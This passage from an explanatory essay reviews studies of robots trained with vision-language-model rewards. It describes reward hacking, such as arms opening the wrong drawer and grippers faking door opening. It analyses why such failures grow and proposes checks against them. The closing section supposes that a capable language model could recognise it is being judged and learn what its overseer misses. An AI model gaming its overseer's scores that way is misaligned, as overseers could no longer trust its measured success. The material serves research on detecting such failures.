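Later experiments found clearer cases. When Fu and colleagues used an image-text reward for opening a door, the robot moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. When the task was to close a window, the robot moved close to the window and stopped. They argue that a larger model could make such rewards more accurate but is unlikely to fix them completely, because the model has never been trained on the task. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by comparing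 model sizes.

Larger general-purpose models haven't solved the problem so far. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from random starting policies on 40 tasks, with only a VLM's scores as the reward. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro provided the scores, the policies quickly found behaviour that was scored as success even though the robot hadn't done the task. Schroeder and colleagues' own model, a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, taught robots 24 of the tasks, while the strongest alternatives taught fewer than ten. Policies could still exploit it, but less easily. Schroeder and colleagues had trained it on videos of clumsy and failed attempts, including recordings played backwards so that the robot seemed to undo its work.

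The most careful study of this problem is by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack* (a different group from the one behind TADPoLe). They told a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. Its starting policy did so in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it further with different rewards, including Robometer, another model built to score robot videos:

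| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's true completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the true signal.

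Baumli and colleagues could have missed a problem like this. They looked for the point where true reward falls while the VLM's reward keeps rising. But in the drawer experiment, the success rate rose along with the number of wrong drawers, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

Robometer's overall accuracy also hid its weakness on difficult cases. Given one successful and one failed attempt picked at random, it scores the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failed attempt opened the wrong drawer, this falls to 54%, barely better than chance. Most failed attempts accomplish almost nothing and are easy to recognise, so they raise the average.

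Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes grow. Suppose training raises the expected reward but also penalises the policy for moving away from where it started. In the ideal solution, each outcome's share of the episodes changes according to

$$\text{new share} \;\propto\; \text{old share} \times e^{kr}$$

where $r$ is the outcome's reward and $k$ measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting policy. When $k$ is small, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all episodes. It doesn't have to score higher than success. In the drawer task, Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 overall, so both became more common.

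We can apply the same formula to a hypothetical humanoid whose starting policy kneels in 5% of episodes (reward 0.64), crouches in 5% (reward 0.61) and does something else in 90% (reward 0.30).

| Strength $k$ | Kneeling | Crouching | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 19% | 17% | 64% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 1% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 0% |

Kneeling has the highest reward throughout, and its share rises in every row. But crouching becomes seven times as common before it declines. If crouching had even a slightly higher reward than kneeling, the last row would be almost all crouching.

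The 2023 humanoid probably belongs near the bottom of this table. SAC doesn't penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, and training lasted for ten million steps. With that much optimisation, the policy settles on the highest-scoring pose, which fits the almost all-or-nothing success rates. The researchers may have seen so little hacking with ViT-bigG-14 because, for the five poses the humanoid learned, the correct pose scored highest among those it could find.

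The drawer results don't depend on generative models. Luo and colleagues did a separate set of 20 training runs with either Robometer or LIV, which scores the last frame by its similarity to the instruction, much as the CLIP reward does. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of these runs, including some with each reward. The five successful poses are still good evidence that a policy can train for a long time on a CLIP reward without exploiting it. But a large model doesn't guarantee this on a new task, and RoboReward 8B already has about three times as many parameters as ViT-bigG-14.

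### What the sentence and the picture leave out

Rocamonde and colleagues expect some problems to remain even with larger models. For example, a sentence may not contain enough information about what the person wants, and they think this risk will grow as tasks become more complex.

The kneeling task in their experiment is a small example. The prompt was "a humanoid robot kneeling", but the rater counted an episode as a success only if both knees were on the floor. A person on one knee is also kneeling, so a perfect VLM could give the maximum reward to a policy that the rater would fail. No increase in encoder size would fix this, because the prompt left out the requirement for both knees.

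For a pose, the remedy is to add "on both knees". For a household robot told to clear the table, the list of unstated wishes is much longer: don't throw away the letters, don't stack the glasses under the pans, leave the plate of somebody who is still eating. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest specifying such tasks in several steps, for example with a VLM that can discuss the task with the user. Their general definition of the reward already leaves room for this:

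$$R(x) = \text{VLM}(l, \psi(x), c)$$

Here $l$ and $\psi(x)$ are the prompt and the picture, as before, and $c$ is optional context, which could hold the answers from such a conversation. The CLIP reward leaves $c$ empty. Before training, a generative VLM could generate a question about whether the humanoid should kneel on one knee or two. This would work only if the model detected the ambiguity and the person knew the answer.

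A single picture also can't show a process. Two robots can end up beside the same open door, though only one of them opened it. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore suggest video encoders as an extension. The model from Schroeder and colleagues uses video. At each step it receives the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous estimate of progress, then describes what has changed before giving a new score.

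Using video therefore removes one limit that would remain with a larger image encoder. It doesn't help when the instruction is incomplete, because even a recording of every movement doesn't show which ones the person would have objected to.

### Monitoring, and the comparison with AI oversight

Because of these limits, Rocamonde and colleagues say it is crucial to monitor agents trained on automated feedback with checks that don't depend on that feedback. A rising CLIP reward shows only that the agent is getting better at earning that reward. The drawer experiment shows why the checks should count particular kinds of failure as well as successes.

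Some of this checking can happen before training. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy, having someone label the outcomes, and comparing the average reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. If the failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The comparison correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It used 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 in a single training run.

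The check would need changes for the humanoid, because a random policy mostly twitches and falls and would produce no crouches to label. Someone would have to supply the poses by hand, as they would when choosing an encoder.

The researchers also care about monitoring because they see the humanoid as a toy model of one AI overseeing another. They don't suggest that this basic method would be enough to align powerful AI systems. They leave open how reward hacking depends on the size of the overseeing model and on how hard the agent optimises.

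The humanoid is useful for studying this question because anyone can see when the overseer's score is wrong. A person can tell within a second that a crouching figure shouldn't get a high score for kneeling, whereas an expert may need many hours to check a long piece of code or a scientific argument. Researchers could train the same humanoid with several encoders, for different lengths of time, and count both the right and wrong poses.

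The comparison is weakest where the agent is more capable than its overseer. CLIP was trained on billions of captioned pictures, while the humanoid's policy receives only the state of one body, with nothing to indicate that a model is scoring it. The policy finds CLIP's mistakes by trial and error. A capable language model might recognise that another model is judging its work, and could work out what that model tends to miss without finding it by chance first.
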